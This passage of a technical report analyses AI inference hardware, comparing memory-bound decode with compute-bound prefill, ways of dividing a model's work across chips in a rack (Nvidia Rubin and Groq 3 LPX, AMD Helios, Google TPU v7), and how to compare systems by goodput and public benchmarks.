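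| 780 | 193 GB | 121 | 94,300 | does not fit | does not fit |

These figures are upper limits, because real chips don't sustain their full bandwidth, serving software needs some memory for itself, and some experts are used more than others. Going from one user to ten nearly quadruples the data the chip reads, because the ten tokens mostly need different experts. At 100 users the chip reads 91% of the experts, so one more user adds less than 0.4 GB. At 375 it reads practically all of them, and one more user adds only about 0.05 GB. Going from 100 users to 780 raises the MI455X's total output almost sixfold but slows each user by only a quarter.

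Even then, the chip is far from compute-bound. Each token takes two operations for each of the 13 billion weights in use and roughly 13 billion more for attention, or about 40 billion in total. For 780 users, the MI455X needs 1.6 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and 8.3 milliseconds to read from memory. A full Rubin needs 0.9 and 9.0 milliseconds. On both chips, memory fills up long before the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

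On these numbers, doubling the bandwidth would halve the time per token, while doubling the arithmetic speed would not change it. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) modelled larger deployments and found that doubling bandwidth cut the time by 39–49%, while doubling arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

But sometimes an operator gains more from extra memory capacity than from extra bandwidth. In the earlier example, the coding assistant's operator allowed 50 milliseconds per output token. A full MI455X running V4-Flash is well inside that limit, so faster replies would help little. Another 100 GB of memory would make room for about 280 more conversations.

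Speculative decoding partly avoids the bandwidth limit. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. If V4-Flash checks four drafted tokens and accepts three, it reads about 20 GB, or 6.6 GB per accepted token instead of 10. The formula then gives the shortest time per pass, which may produce more than one token.

### Ma and Patterson's diagnosis

Ma and Patterson reach the same conclusion about decode from the history of the hardware. They write that between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. The critical intensity rose almost fivefold as a result, so a calculation that had kept an old chip busy could leave a new one mostly idle. They expect the gap to keep growing. They say the industry designed its data-centre chips mainly for training, which resembles prefill, and then sold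 smaller versions for inference.

Their growth figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and language models don't. AMD's latest chip gives mixed evidence on the trend at lower precision. AMD claims it has up to 4 times the 8-bit arithmetic and 2.9 times the bandwidth of the previous model, the MI355X, so the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth widened. At 16 bits the arithmetic only doubled, so the gap narrowed. The 8-bit comparison is more relevant because operators are moving towards fewer bits, but the gap doesn't have to widen with every generation. AMD narrowed it at 16 bits by using a faster kind of memory and fitting 50% more stacks.

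Extra stacks are expensive. Ma and Patterson find that the price of HBM rose 1.35 times from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte of capacity and per gigabyte per second of bandwidth. At those prices, a designer who wanted twice the bandwidth in 2025 had to pay 2.7 times as much as in 2023. From 2022 to 2025, by contrast, the price of ordinary server memory fell to 0.54 times its starting level for capacity and 0.45 times for bandwidth. Ma and Patterson attribute the rise in HBM prices to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser chips, a cause that would outlast a temporary shortage.

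They also blame interconnect latency, the delay on each link between chips. V4-Flash, for example, passes 4,096 numbers between layers for each token, or about 8 KB at 16 bits. Rubin's links can send that much in roughly 5 billionths of a second. But Hadidi puts the delay for each hop between closely linked chips at 0.5 to 2 millionths of a second, at least 90 times as long, so doubling the links' bandwidth would save almost no time.

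The delays add up because the chips exchange results in every layer. Suppose an operator splits V4-Flash between two MI455Xs to speed up a single reply, and the chips exchange data twice per layer, or 86 times per token. Each chip reads half the data, so the reading time per token falls from 0.43 to 0.21 milliseconds. If the links delay each exchange by 2 millionths of a second, they add 0.17 milliseconds per token, which cancels most of the gain and leaves the reply about 10% quicker. If they delay each exchange by only 0.5 millionths of a second, they add 0.04 milliseconds, and the reply is about 40% quicker.

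### When arithmetic is the limit

By the same rule, computation is the limit when a chip can use each weight on many tokens, mainly during prefill. For the programmer's 21,026 input tokens, V4-Flash needs about 550 trillion operations, not counting attention. An MI455X needs at least 27 milliseconds to do these operations but only 6.6 milliseconds to read all the weights. For a Rubin, the times are 31 and 8 milliseconds. More memory bandwidth therefore wouldn't shorten prefill on either chip.

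Prefill can also be memory-bound. On the MI455X, V4-Flash crosses the critical intensity at around 5,000 input tokens. When the programmer asks a 26-token follow-up question and the file is already in the cache, the chip spends about 3 milliseconds reading weights and 0.03 milliseconds on arithmetic. An operator who keeps caches between turns therefore makes some compute-bound work memory-bound.

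Like a long prompt, a large batch of short conversations can be limited by compute rather than memory. V4-Flash would become compute-bound in decode at about 5,000 users with 1,000 tokens each. Their main caches would take only 18 GB, so memory capacity wouldn't prevent this. A popular chat service or an overnight job that sorts millions of short documents could reach that batch size. A dense model with 8-bit weights would need only about 430 users, roughly a twelfth as many as the mixture-of-experts V4-Flash, because every token uses every weight.

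Batching doesn't help long conversations in the same way. Patel and Singh conclude that attention in decode stays memory-bound at any batch size because each user has a separate cache. In GPT-3's design, attention performs about one operation per byte of cache it reads. In Llama 3 70B, eight heads share each key and value, which raises that to 8. V4-Flash reaches about 256 because all 64 of its heads reuse the same entries, but the MI455X needs 858.

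Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are compute-bound for a different reason. They draft the whole output at once and refine it over many passes, so each pass processes every part together. A dense text model that generated a 500-token reply this way, with 8-bit weights, would have an intensity of about 1,000. Diffusion is the only AI model trend on Ma and Patterson's list that increases demand for arithmetic alone. The others, including reasoning and long contexts, mainly strain memory.

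DeepSeek's design choices suggest that arithmetic still matters a good deal for language models too. Its engineers built V4.1-Flash for agents, programs that read long files and the output of other software before writing fairly little. They cut the cache to a quarter, but they also rearranged the model so that prefill uses 8 billion weights per token, compared with 16 billion for decode. This second change would have been largely wasted if only memory mattered.

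### How much of JPR's claim this supports

JPR is right that memory matters more than peak arithmetic for long conversations with a current mixture-of-experts model, because reading from memory takes five to ten times as long as calculating, even on a full chip. Suppliers that improve memory bandwidth, capacity or cache handling are therefore working on the main limit in decode. But the calculation doesn't support judging chips by memory alone for all inference, since a chip with more arithmetic can do better on prefill and short requests. It also doesn't show whether memory makers can produce enough HBM.

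Memory also can't be reduced to a single metric. When running V4-Flash, the MI455X can hold about 107% more long conversations than Rubin, and for the same number of users it can produce each token at most 21% faster. A buyer would want to know both figures, and neither matches the 50% advantage that JPR's 432 GB suggests.

Ma and Patterson had already made the case for memory in January, but the amount of memory a model needs changed in both directions in the third quarter of 2026. V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache than V4-Flash but nearly twice as many weights, 552 billion, plus a 196-billion-weight lookup table that is read only in small parts. If DeepSeek stores the 552 billion weights mostly in 4 bits, they take nearly 300 GB, which is too much for one Rubin. An MI455X could hold them and still have room for roughly 1,500 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, provided the lookup table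 were stored elsewhere. A buyer who compared the chips using V4-Flash would have found either one adequate, but a few months later only AMD's could have run V4.1-Flash on a single chip.

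## Dividing one model's work among the machines in a rack

JPR's claim that inference has become a "rack-scale" problem is useful to a buyer only if the same chips perform differently depending on how an operator divides a model's work among them. The operator has to decide whether to run prefill and decode on the same chips, whether to split decode in two, and how many chips to put in each group.

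### Whether to separate prefill from decode

In the simplest arrangement, every chip handles both phases, but a long prefill can then delay other users' replies. Suppose the programmer's 21,026-token request reaches an MI455X that is writing replies for other users with Llama 3 70B. At 16 bits, the prefill needs at least 0.59 seconds of arithmetic. If the chip does it all at once, every other reply stops for that long, although the operator in the earlier example allowed only 50 milliseconds per output token.

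Software can reduce the problem by splitting the prompt into chunks and processing one chunk alongside each decode step. Other users then get slightly slower tokens instead of a long pause, and the chunks use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle waiting for memory. In one set of tests, Hadidi estimated that shared chips could reach up to 2.6 times the goodput of the best separated design. This is an upper bound because it assumes that prefill never slows decode. It also comes from the weakest part of Hadidi's model, which failed its main check against measured comparisons of shared and separated serving.

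The alternative is disaggregated serving, which Hadidi describes as standard industry practice. The prefill chips must then hand the KV cache over to the decode chips, once per request:

handover time = input tokens × cache bytes per token ÷ usable link speed

The next table applies this to the programmer's 21,026 tokens, assuming that software achieves 80% of the link's nominal speed. Llama 2 7B is an older, smaller Meta model that accepts only 4,096 tokens, so its row is hypothetical. The fastest link in the table has the same speed that Hadidi lists for each Rubin GPU's network connection outside its rack.

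| Model | Cache | 25 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11 GB | 4.4 s | 1.1 s | 69 ms |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.9 GB | 2.8 s | 0.7 s | 43 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.075 GB | 30 ms | 7.5 ms | 0.5 ms |

With V4-Flash, the handover takes negligible time even over ordinary Ethernet. If the user had to wait for the cache to arrive, the handover with Llama 3 70B on the slowest link would take nearly all of the 3 seconds that the operator allows for the first token. The model's design can therefore matter more to this decision than the network does.

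Real handovers can take longer than the formula suggests. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HAWK*, built a system that used Nvidia A100 GPUs for prefill and Tenstorrent chips for decode. They found that copying data through the host computers' memory took 1.83 to 5.25 times as long as sending it directly, even between two GPUs. Chips from different makers also arrange the cache differently in memory, so the system has to reorder it. Doing this during the transfer brought the time for 2.5 gigabytes to within 0.4% of a direct GPU-to-GPU transfer. The mixed system performed within 8% of an all-GPU one and did up to 26% more work per unit of power.

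### What separation gains

The largest published gain in this group of studies comes from a simulation in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (Forys, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It covered eight language models serving 500 requests that arrived at 125 a second. Replies averaged 1,000 tokens, and the researchers varied the input length. They compared shared and separated chips under a fixed hourly cost, using GPUs that Amazon rents out, and again under a fixed power budget, using hypothetical chips whose arithmetic and memory they could choose freely.

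They report that separating prefill and decode on current GPUs raises throughput by up to 75%. Other figures in the same paper are 82% for agents, 29% for an ordinary chatbot and 164% for one model in one test. All of these except the chatbot figure are best cases, and the detailed results are much less even:

| Input length compared with output | GPUs: models that gained | Imaginary chips: models that gained |
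|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Equal | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| One hundred times | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

At equal lengths on GPUs, separation gave between one hundredth and 2.64 times the throughput of shared chips. The hundredfold loss is probably due more to the division that the search happened to choose than to separation itself. Forys and colleagues checked parts of the simulator, such as its calculation and transfer times, against a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They did not check complete serving runs, so they did not test the scheduling effects that partly determine whether separation improves throughput.

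*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) measured Llama 2 7B on one A100 and on GroqRack, an older 72-card Groq system that keeps the whole model in SRAM. For an input of 1,600 tokens, the A100 produced the first token in 0.10 seconds and GroqRack in 4.07 seconds, because the Groq software fed in the prompt one token at a time. In decode, GroqRack was about four times as fast, taking 3 milliseconds per token compared with 12 to 14 for the A100.

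The researchers then calculated what would happen if the A100 did the prefill and GroqRack the decode. They didn't build the pairing. Compared with using the A100 alone, it shortens the total wait when:

input tokens × transfer time per token < output tokens × time saved per output token

On a 25 Gb/s link, each input token takes 0.21 milliseconds to transfer, and the pairing breaks even when the output is 1/52 to 1/42 the length of the input. At 100 Gb/s, it breaks even at about 1/200 to 1/170. The programmer's request has 21,026 input tokens and 500 output tokens, an output-to-input ratio of 1/42. If the measurements held at that length, moving the cache over the slower link would take 4.4 seconds and save 4.4 to 5.5 seconds of decode.

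This result applies to serving one user at a time. The A100 produced more tokens in total than GroqRack when it served more than four requests at once, and the GroqRack software couldn't serve even two at once. Usami and colleagues also left out cost, which matters when comparing a single GPU with a system that adds 72 cards.

The two studies seem to disagree about long inputs because they measure different things. Usami and colleagues find that a very long input weakens the case for separation, while Forys and colleagues, studying imaginary chips, find that only long inputs make it worthwhile. A longer input always lengthens the handover and so the wait for an individual user. But it also gives a separate group of prefill chips enough work to stay busy, which can raise the system's total output. An operator needs to know whether waiting time or total output is the bigger problem before either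 result is much help.

### Whether to split decode again

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, and in a mixture-of-experts model it contains the experts.

With larger batches, chips can reuse the experts' weights across users, but they must still read each user's cache separately. An operator can therefore run attention on one group of chips and the experts on another, so that the expert chips can batch tokens from many attention chips together. Engineers call this attention/feed-forward disaggregation. According to Hadidi, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reports using it on nearly 10,000 GPUs.

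Placing the experts on different machines creates constant traffic, because each token's data must go to the experts and back in every layer that has them. That makes 116 crossings per output token in DeepSeek-V3 and 86 in V4-Flash. At 16 bits, V4-Flash sends about 8 KB per crossing, or 0.7 MB per output token, even if each crossing carries only one copy. After 107 output tokens, this traffic exceeds the entire KV cache that the operator had to transfer for the programmer's file. The 500-token reply generates about 350 MB.

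Network delay can be a bigger problem than the volume of data. Hadidi estimates that each hop on the network between racks takes 4 millionths of a second, which adds 0.34 milliseconds per token over 86 crossings. An MI455X serving one user with V4-Flash takes only 0.43 milliseconds to read its data, so the delay would cancel most of the time that faster expert chips could save. With 780 users, the chip takes 8.3 milliseconds per step, and the same delay adds only 4%.

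### Keeping both groups busy

If the attention chips wait for the experts to answer, and the experts then wait for the attention chips, both are idle for much of the time. Operators avoid this by dividing the users into small batches. While the experts process one batch, the attention chips work on another. A simplified version of Hadidi's formula, with the same delay in each direction, gives the time that one layer takes:

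time per layer = the larger of (number of batches × slowest single step) and (attention + feed-forward + two transfers)

Suppose attention and feed-forward each take 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) per batch, and each transfer takes 20.

- With one batch, the layer takes 140 microseconds and each group works for 36% of the time.
- With two, it still takes 140, and each group works for 71% of the time.
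- With three, it takes 150, and neither group waits.

Three batches produce 2.8 times as many tokens as one, but each user's tokens arrive slightly later, and the caches for all three batches must fit in memory at the same time. If each transfer took 60 microseconds instead of 20, the layer would take 220 microseconds, and both groups would again be idle about a third of the time.

More batches can't make up for a difference in speed between the two groups of chips. If attention took 100 microseconds and the experts' feed-forward step took 20, two batches would keep the attention chips fully busy but leave the expert chips idle 80% of the time. Speeding up the experts would not produce tokens any sooner. Hadidi found a similar case when moving the experts to faster GPUs. This saved feed-forward time equal to 18% of the original time per output token, but users got their tokens no sooner because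 attention was still the slowest step.

### What Hadidi found about splitting decode

Hadidi's study tests whether the second split is worthwhile when an operator can also improve the simpler design. Its model covers four kinds of accelerator, based on Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, d-Matrix's Raptor and Groq 3 LPX, and four imagined future language models, each extending a published one. For every combination, a search looks for the best division of the work within a 128-kilowatt power limit. The main tests use 32,000 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, with limits of 5 seconds for the first token and 50 milliseconds for each later one.

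Hadidi counts a difference between designs only if it exceeds 9%, to allow for the error in such models, and if the same design stays ahead at every tested combination of high and low hardware specifications. Splitting decode produced no lead that met both conditions. When all the chips were of one kind, the split changed goodput per kilowatt by between −10.4% and +8.1%. The 8.1% gain arose because the split design left enough power for an eleventh copy of the prefill system, one more than the simpler design, and not because decode improved.

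A wider test varied the length of the conversation and the speed limit. The two designs were within 9% of each other in 579 of 768 cases. The design that split decode was ahead by more than 9% in 101 cases and behind by more than 9% in 88. Hadidi then let the simpler design choose the size of its decode group more finely. The design that split decode kept only 18 of its 101 leads, while the simpler design kept 86 of its 88. Only the simpler design had this extra freedom, and giving it to both restored some of the lost leads.

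Published measurements look more favorable to the split. One system, FastAFD, produced 1.35 to 1.45 times as much decode output per GPU as a tuned system that kept decode together. Hadidi's model closely reproduced this result for FastAFD's own set-ups. But with both designs in their best arrangements for the same number of GPUs, the model predicted 6% less output from the split. Comparing the split with a fixed alternative can therefore show a gain that better tuning would also have brought.

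Splitting decode did beat the simpler design in some cases. For a conversation with a million tokens already in the cache, it led by 32% and stayed ahead at every combination of specifications. It also led by 9.2% for a model with a large cache when only eight chips shared fast links, although sizing the simpler design more finely cut this lead to 2.8%.

Forys and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different method. On hypothetical chips, with inputs 100 times as long as outputs, the best design for six of the eight models divided both prefill and decode into attention and feed-forward. The search gave decode attention a lot of memory and very little arithmetic, and gave the decode experts 10 to 100 times as much arithmetic. When the search was limited to rented GPUs, it could not use chips that differed this much. It picked the same H100 chip for 31 of 32 groups, and separating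 only prefill from decode did as well as the finer division or better for six of the eight models. Splitting decode therefore makes most sense when the operator can buy two very different chips.

Hadidi's main tests don't settle the question for the pair of chips Nvidia sells. Holding all the experts in Groq chips exceeded the 128-kilowatt power budget, so the search never chose that arrangement. Hadidi's performance model also greatly overestimates the absolute output of single systems, and nobody has published a measured comparison that spans two of the kinds of chip it covers. Hadidi worked at d-Matrix, which makes one of the four accelerators, but wrote the paper independently.

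### How many chips to give each group

The best division keeps every group equally busy. In a rack of 72 MI455Xs running V4-Flash, the programmer's prompt needs at least 27 milliseconds on a prefill chip. If each decode chip serves 100 users and produces 16,100 tokens a second in total, a 500-token reply accounts for 31 milliseconds of its time. Ignoring transfer time, the best split is therefore 27 to 31, or about 34 chips for prefill and 38 for decode.

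Now suppose everyone asks short follow-up questions, and the old caches are still available. Each prefill takes only about 3 milliseconds, so seven prefill chips are enough for 65 decode chips. An operator who kept the original split of 34 prefill and 38 decode chips would leave the prefill chips idle 89% of the time. Moving 27 of them to decode would raise the number of replies by 71%.

The split also depends on how many users each decode chip serves. If each served 780 users instead of 100, it would spend only about 5 milliseconds on each reply, and the original prompts would need 60 prefill chips and 12 decode chips. Each user would get tokens about a quarter more slowly, so the sizes of the two groups depend partly on how long a wait between tokens the operator will accept.

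The choice of model can change the split just as much. For inputs of about 100,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000, the search by Forys and colleagues assigned 80 of 112 GPUs to prefill with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 48 of 112 with Llama 4 Maverick and 40 of 120 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. An operator who divided the GPUs for one of these models and then switched to another would start with the wrong split.

Hadidi measured how much goodput a system loses when such decisions are fixed early. He took the best system for one set of conditions, then changed the language model, the length of the conversation, the hardware specifications or the goal, and let only the number of users per batch adjust. The median loss was 36% of the goodput of the best system for the new conditions. Choosing new group sizes and a new way of spreading the model over the same chips cut the loss to 9%. Adding a 25% reserve of chips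 or power cut it further, to 5%, while doubling the speed of the links between groups barely helped.

The goal can change which chip is best. When Hadidi judged systems by goodput per chip package, card or tray instead of per kilowatt, six of the eight best systems switched from the TPU-like chip to the GPU. A company short of electricity could therefore be right to buy different machines from a company short of floor space.

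### How Nvidia, AMD and Google divide the work

The systems that JPR names differ mainly in whether the supplier has already built a division of the work into the hardware. The table lists the chips that share one set of fast links. Google's entry is TPU v7 (Ironwood), which came before the two 2026 generations.

| System | Chips in one group | Links inside the group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | 1.5 TB/s each way per GPU | In production |
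| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 256 LP30 chips | 96 per chip, at 112 Gb/s each | In full production since August 2026 |
| AMD Helios | 72 MI455X GPUs | Ethernet, in HPE's version | In full production since July 2026; HPE's racks due by the end of the year |
| Google TPU v7 | Up to 9,216 chips | 0.6 TB/s each way per chip | In use |

Nvidia is the only one of the three with a separate rack for part of decode. Groq 3 LPX has 128 GB of SRAM spread over its chips, and Nvidia puts the combined speed of the links between them at 640 terabytes a second. In a technical post, Nvidia describes three ways to use LPX with a Vera Rubin rack:

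- Rubin does the prefill and hands over the cache, and LPX does all of the decode.
- Rubin keeps the cache and does the attention, while LPX runs the feed-forward layers.
- For speculative decoding, LPX drafts tokens and Rubin checks them with the large model.

Each arrangement has a different weak point. If LPX does all the decoding, the weights and caches have to fit in its SRAM. V4-Flash takes about 154 GB, so it would need two LPX racks. Putting only the experts there doesn't help much, since they take 147 GB even at 4 bits per weight. The drafting arrangement sends very little data between the racks, only tokens, but its speed depends on how often the large model accepts the drafts.

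The two racks also have to be synchronized. The LPX compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chips, schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, while the GPUs schedule theirs while running. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a live report of Nvidia's talk at a chip conference in August, describes a reconfigurable chip that acts as a bridge between them. It also reports that total output per watt falls as an operator moves more work to LPX. GPUs alone remain the better choice when a longer wait for each token is acceptable.

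The best-known speed figure for LPX comes from a model with 31 billion weights, which is small enough to fit in LPX's own memory, so it doesn't test this pairing. Nvidia's graph for a model with 2 trillion weights on both racks is a projection. JPR's account doesn't test the pairing either. In *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, Peddie (2026) attributes the ways of dividing the work to "the supplied material", which appears to be Nvidia's.

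Nvidia announced full production of LPX on 24 August and named Nebius as the first AI cloud company to adopt it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes the adoption as a plan to add LPX to Nebius's service, so the announcement doesn't show that customers were already using it.

In AMD's Helios, software divides the work. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) lists 72 MI455X GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4 per rack, and *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (ServerNews, 2026) adds that the GPUs sit in 18 nodes of four. An operator could assign eight nodes to prefill and ten to decode in the morning, then change the numbers in the afternoon. AMD also sells the same rack for training, according to *AMD unveils Helios rack-scale AI platform to target hyperscale buildouts* (Chen, 2026). The drawback is that every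 GPU carries 432 GB of expensive memory, including those that only do prefill.

A newer version, the MI450X, may help with that. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, says it has less memory but "keeps Helios throughput". This would suit prefill, for which the search by Forys and colleagues mostly chose chips with the most arithmetic and little memory. But the MI450X can't keep the same throughput on every workload, because a chip with less memory serves fewer users when long conversations fill it.

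AMD said in July that Helios was in full production and would ship in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026) still described the computer maker HPE as "slated to ship" its version before the end of the year. That version connects the GPUs through an Ethernet switch that HPE designed with Broadcom. So in early December, a buyer might still have had only a delivery date for Helios to compare with a working Vera Rubin machine.

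Google's TPU v7 shows that a rack isn't always the right unit for dividing a model's work. Hadidi lists up to 9,216 of these chips in one group, far more than fit in a cabinet. Outside the group, each chip's connection drops from 600 to 12.5 gigabytes a second, a factor of 48. For Rubin the factor is only 7.5, but the drop comes after 72 chips. Google can therefore divide work among many more chips over fast links, but transfers slow down more when data has to leave the group. Customers of Google's two 2026 generations should ask for the same figures, because they determine which transfers will be slow.

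### How a bad division shows itself

Idle chips are the easiest sign to find if the operator measures each group separately, but an average over the whole rack can hide them. In the example with 34 prefill chips and 38 decode chips, the follow-up questions left the prefill chips idle 89% of the time and kept the decode chips completely busy, so the rack was 58% busy on average. It couldn't have served any more users, even though that average might look like spare capacity. Idle time in both groups at once suggests a problem with the link or too few batches. When Hadidi tested one split design with a single batch, both of its decode groups were busy less than 60% of the time.

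The location of a queue shows which group of chips is too small. If requests wait before prefill, the time to first token rises while the time per output token stays the same. A queue before decode also delays the reply, but adding prefill chips would only make it longer. A decode queue can form because the chips have run out of memory, rather than because they are too slow. Usami and colleagues gave an A100 32 requests with 1,600 tokens in and 1,600 out. The requests' caches needed room for 102,400 tokens, but the GPU had room for only 45,584, so the software held some requests back. Output fell to 553 tokens a second, from 2,144 with short requests, though part of the drop came from reading the longer caches.

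Fixing a memory shortage may not require new hardware. In one of Hadidi's tests, a system designed for conversations of 32,000 tokens ran out of memory at 34,000. Changing the number of users per batch let it handle 168,000.

A saturated link is harder to spot because the averages can look good. In *PDD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in which prefill and decode run in different data centres. A group that handles 80 requests a second, each with 64,000 tokens of context, can need over 180 Gb/s to send its caches, but affordable links between data centres carry only 10 to 100 Gb/s. Of the agents' requests they recorded, 71% had short replies, and for these, moving the cache took 43% to 56% of the total wait.

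The researchers then kept old caches at the decode end, so on average only a tenth of each cache had to be sent. With a realistic mix of requests on a 20 Gb/s line, half of the transfers finished within 0.25 seconds, but the slowest 1% took at least about 19 seconds. With a more even mix and the same average, the transfers used up every available connection, and requests waited another 1.7 seconds in a queue. An operator looking only at the average amount of data would have expected the two cases to perform alike.

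Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by placing a few decode chips next to the prefill chips. The nearby decode chips start the reply while the cache travels, then pass the work to the distant group. This cut the 90th-percentile time to first token by about 46% compared with ordinary separation of prefill and decode between data centres.

### In what sense inference is a system problem

JPR's claim holds in the sense that nobody can work out a rack's goodput from the specifications of one chip, because goodput also depends on the group sizes, the links, the language model and the mix of requests. The strongest evidence comes from Hadidi's tests, where changing only how the chips were used cut the loss from 36% to 9%.

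But individual chips still matter a great deal. In Hadidi's tests, doubling memory bandwidth shortened decode far more than doubling arithmetic speed did. Arithmetic speed also matters to the whole system, because prefill used 38% to 85% of the power in the same designs when there were no caches to reuse. A faster prefill chip can free power for more decode chips, and a test of decode alone would miss that gain.

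For very fast replies, a second kind of chip may well be worth having. For ordinary speeds, the studies support a system whose groups the operator can resize as the work changes. A buyer should ask the supplier how long resizing takes and whether the rack has to stop serving users during the change. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a buyer needs several kinds of specialised rack from one supplier. Nvidia argued in August that inference would depend on how all the parts of a data centre work together, and it sells most of those parts.

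## Comparing racks by what they deliver

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor way to compare racks because a rack's output can vary widely while its peak stays the same. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two November results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system produced 48,929 output tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and a tenth of the requests waited more than 9.2 seconds for their first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, each user got 161, and that wait fell to 0.2 seconds. The coding assistant's operator allows three seconds for the first token, so it couldn't use the busier setting despite its 61-fold higher output.

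Software also affects a rack's throughput. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, new software alone raised the throughput of the company's previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, by up to 2.7 times between two rounds of a public test.

### What to ask a supplier for

The most useful thing a supplier can provide is a curve of total throughput against speed per user, with the first-token wait at each point. The operator's limits on the two waits then pick out the goodput. Two divisions turn throughput into figures for a budget:

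tokens per megawatt = tokens per second ÷ megawatts used

cost per token = hourly cost ÷ tokens per hour

SemiAnalysis publishes both for GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, on the GB300 NVL72 and AMD's older MI355X. The columns cover three speeds per user, from slowest to fastest.

| | Slowest | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, tokens/s per chip | 17,187 | 9,535 | 5,558 |
| MI355X, tokens/s per chip | 9,599 | 5,720 | 4,325 |
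| GB300, cost per million tokens | $0.037 | $0.067 | $0.115 |
| MI355X, cost per million tokens | $0.043 | $0.073 | $0.096 |

Multiplying tokens per hour by cost per token gives an hourly cost of about $2.30 for the Nvidia chip and $1.50 for AMD's. Nvidia's chip is therefore cheaper per token only where it produces more than 1.53 times as many tokens per hour. It produces 1.67 times as many at the middle speed but only 1.29 times as many at the fastest, where AMD's chip is cheaper per token. Nvidia's chip still produces 27% more tokens per megawatt at the fastest speed, so a company short of electricity might choose it despite the higher cost.

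A buyer should also ask how the supplier measures speed per user. The usual figure starts after the first token, so it leaves out the wait for that token. An end-to-end figure divides the output tokens by the total wait. The earlier 500-token reply, with 2 seconds before the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, runs at 50 tokens a second by the usual measure and 42 end to end. The gap can be far larger when the first token takes longer to arrive. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a scheduling change that raised output by 141% but lengthened the median first-token wait from 36.5 seconds to 59.

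These figures mean little unless the supplier states the model, the precision (how many bits store each number), the context length and the share of input reused from cache. Reuse matters most for agents. In SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions, the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If the cache supplies 95% of the input, the supplier could count that request as 444 tokens (output only), about 7,500 (output and new input) or about 142,000 (everything). The GLM 5.3 figures evidently include input, because otherwise the MI355X would be generating over 1,300 tokens a second for each of its roughly seven sessions.

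### Who runs the public tests

| Test | Run by | Latest results | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference | MLCommons | v6.1, September 2026 | Set requests for several models |
| MLPerf Endpoints | MLCommons | v1.0, November 2026 | Coding and office agents |
| AgentX | SemiAnalysis | Continuous since August 2026 | Recorded coding sessions |
| AA-AgentPerf | Artificial Analysis | Continuous | Private coding sessions |

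MLCommons is an industry consortium, and makers run its tests on their own machines before submitting the results. In the main division of MLPerf Inference, all makers must run the same model and reach a set accuracy, but they may choose the precision, the software and the number of chips. The offline test sets no limit on response time, the server test sets one, and the interactive test sets a stricter one. NVIDIA's best April results for DeepSeek-R1 were 2.49 million tokens a second offline, 1.56 million in the server test and 0.25 million in the interactive test. These results come from several entries, which may differ in size.

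Makers also decide which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* says the April results are only partly comparable because Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different systems, models and scenarios. Google did not enter a TPU in the September 2025 round and left its TPU v7 out of the April one, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

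MLCommons (2026) introduced Endpoints partly because its six-monthly rounds could not keep up with new models. Endpoints sends requests to a system the way a customer's software would and publishes results at many levels of load. It also checks agents' tool calls against reference values, and a separate coding test shows whether a faster set-up has made the model's answers worse.

AgentX is part of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark. It replays 393 sessions that the firm's staff recorded in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the original pauses, growing context and helper agents. SemiAnalysis fixes the sessions, the warm-up and the one-hour measuring period. It replaces the original text with filler to protect privacy. A draft model may guess filler unusually well or badly, which would distort speculative decoding, so SemiAnalysis also fixes how many drafted tokens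 each model accepts, using rates measured on real coding text. Makers may tune nearly everything else, including the serving software, the division of work among chips and whether to keep old caches in ordinary server memory, though they can't yet keep them on disk.

Nvidia wrote the replay program, but Quilici and colleagues maintain their own version to stay neutral. The comparison is still imperfect because each session sends its next request only after the last one finishes, so a faster system gets through more of the data and doesn't do exactly the same work as a slower one.

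Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, keeps its test sessions private so that makers can't tune for them, and gives makers 500 similar sessions to practise on. The inputs average 27,000 tokens, much shorter than in AgentX. At launch, it fixed levels of service and measured how many agents a system could support at each, which is goodput counted in agents. It now publishes a full curve. By default, its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* plots the speed that three-quarters of requests reach or exceed, which a few very fast replies can't raise the way they would raise an average.

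### Results so far

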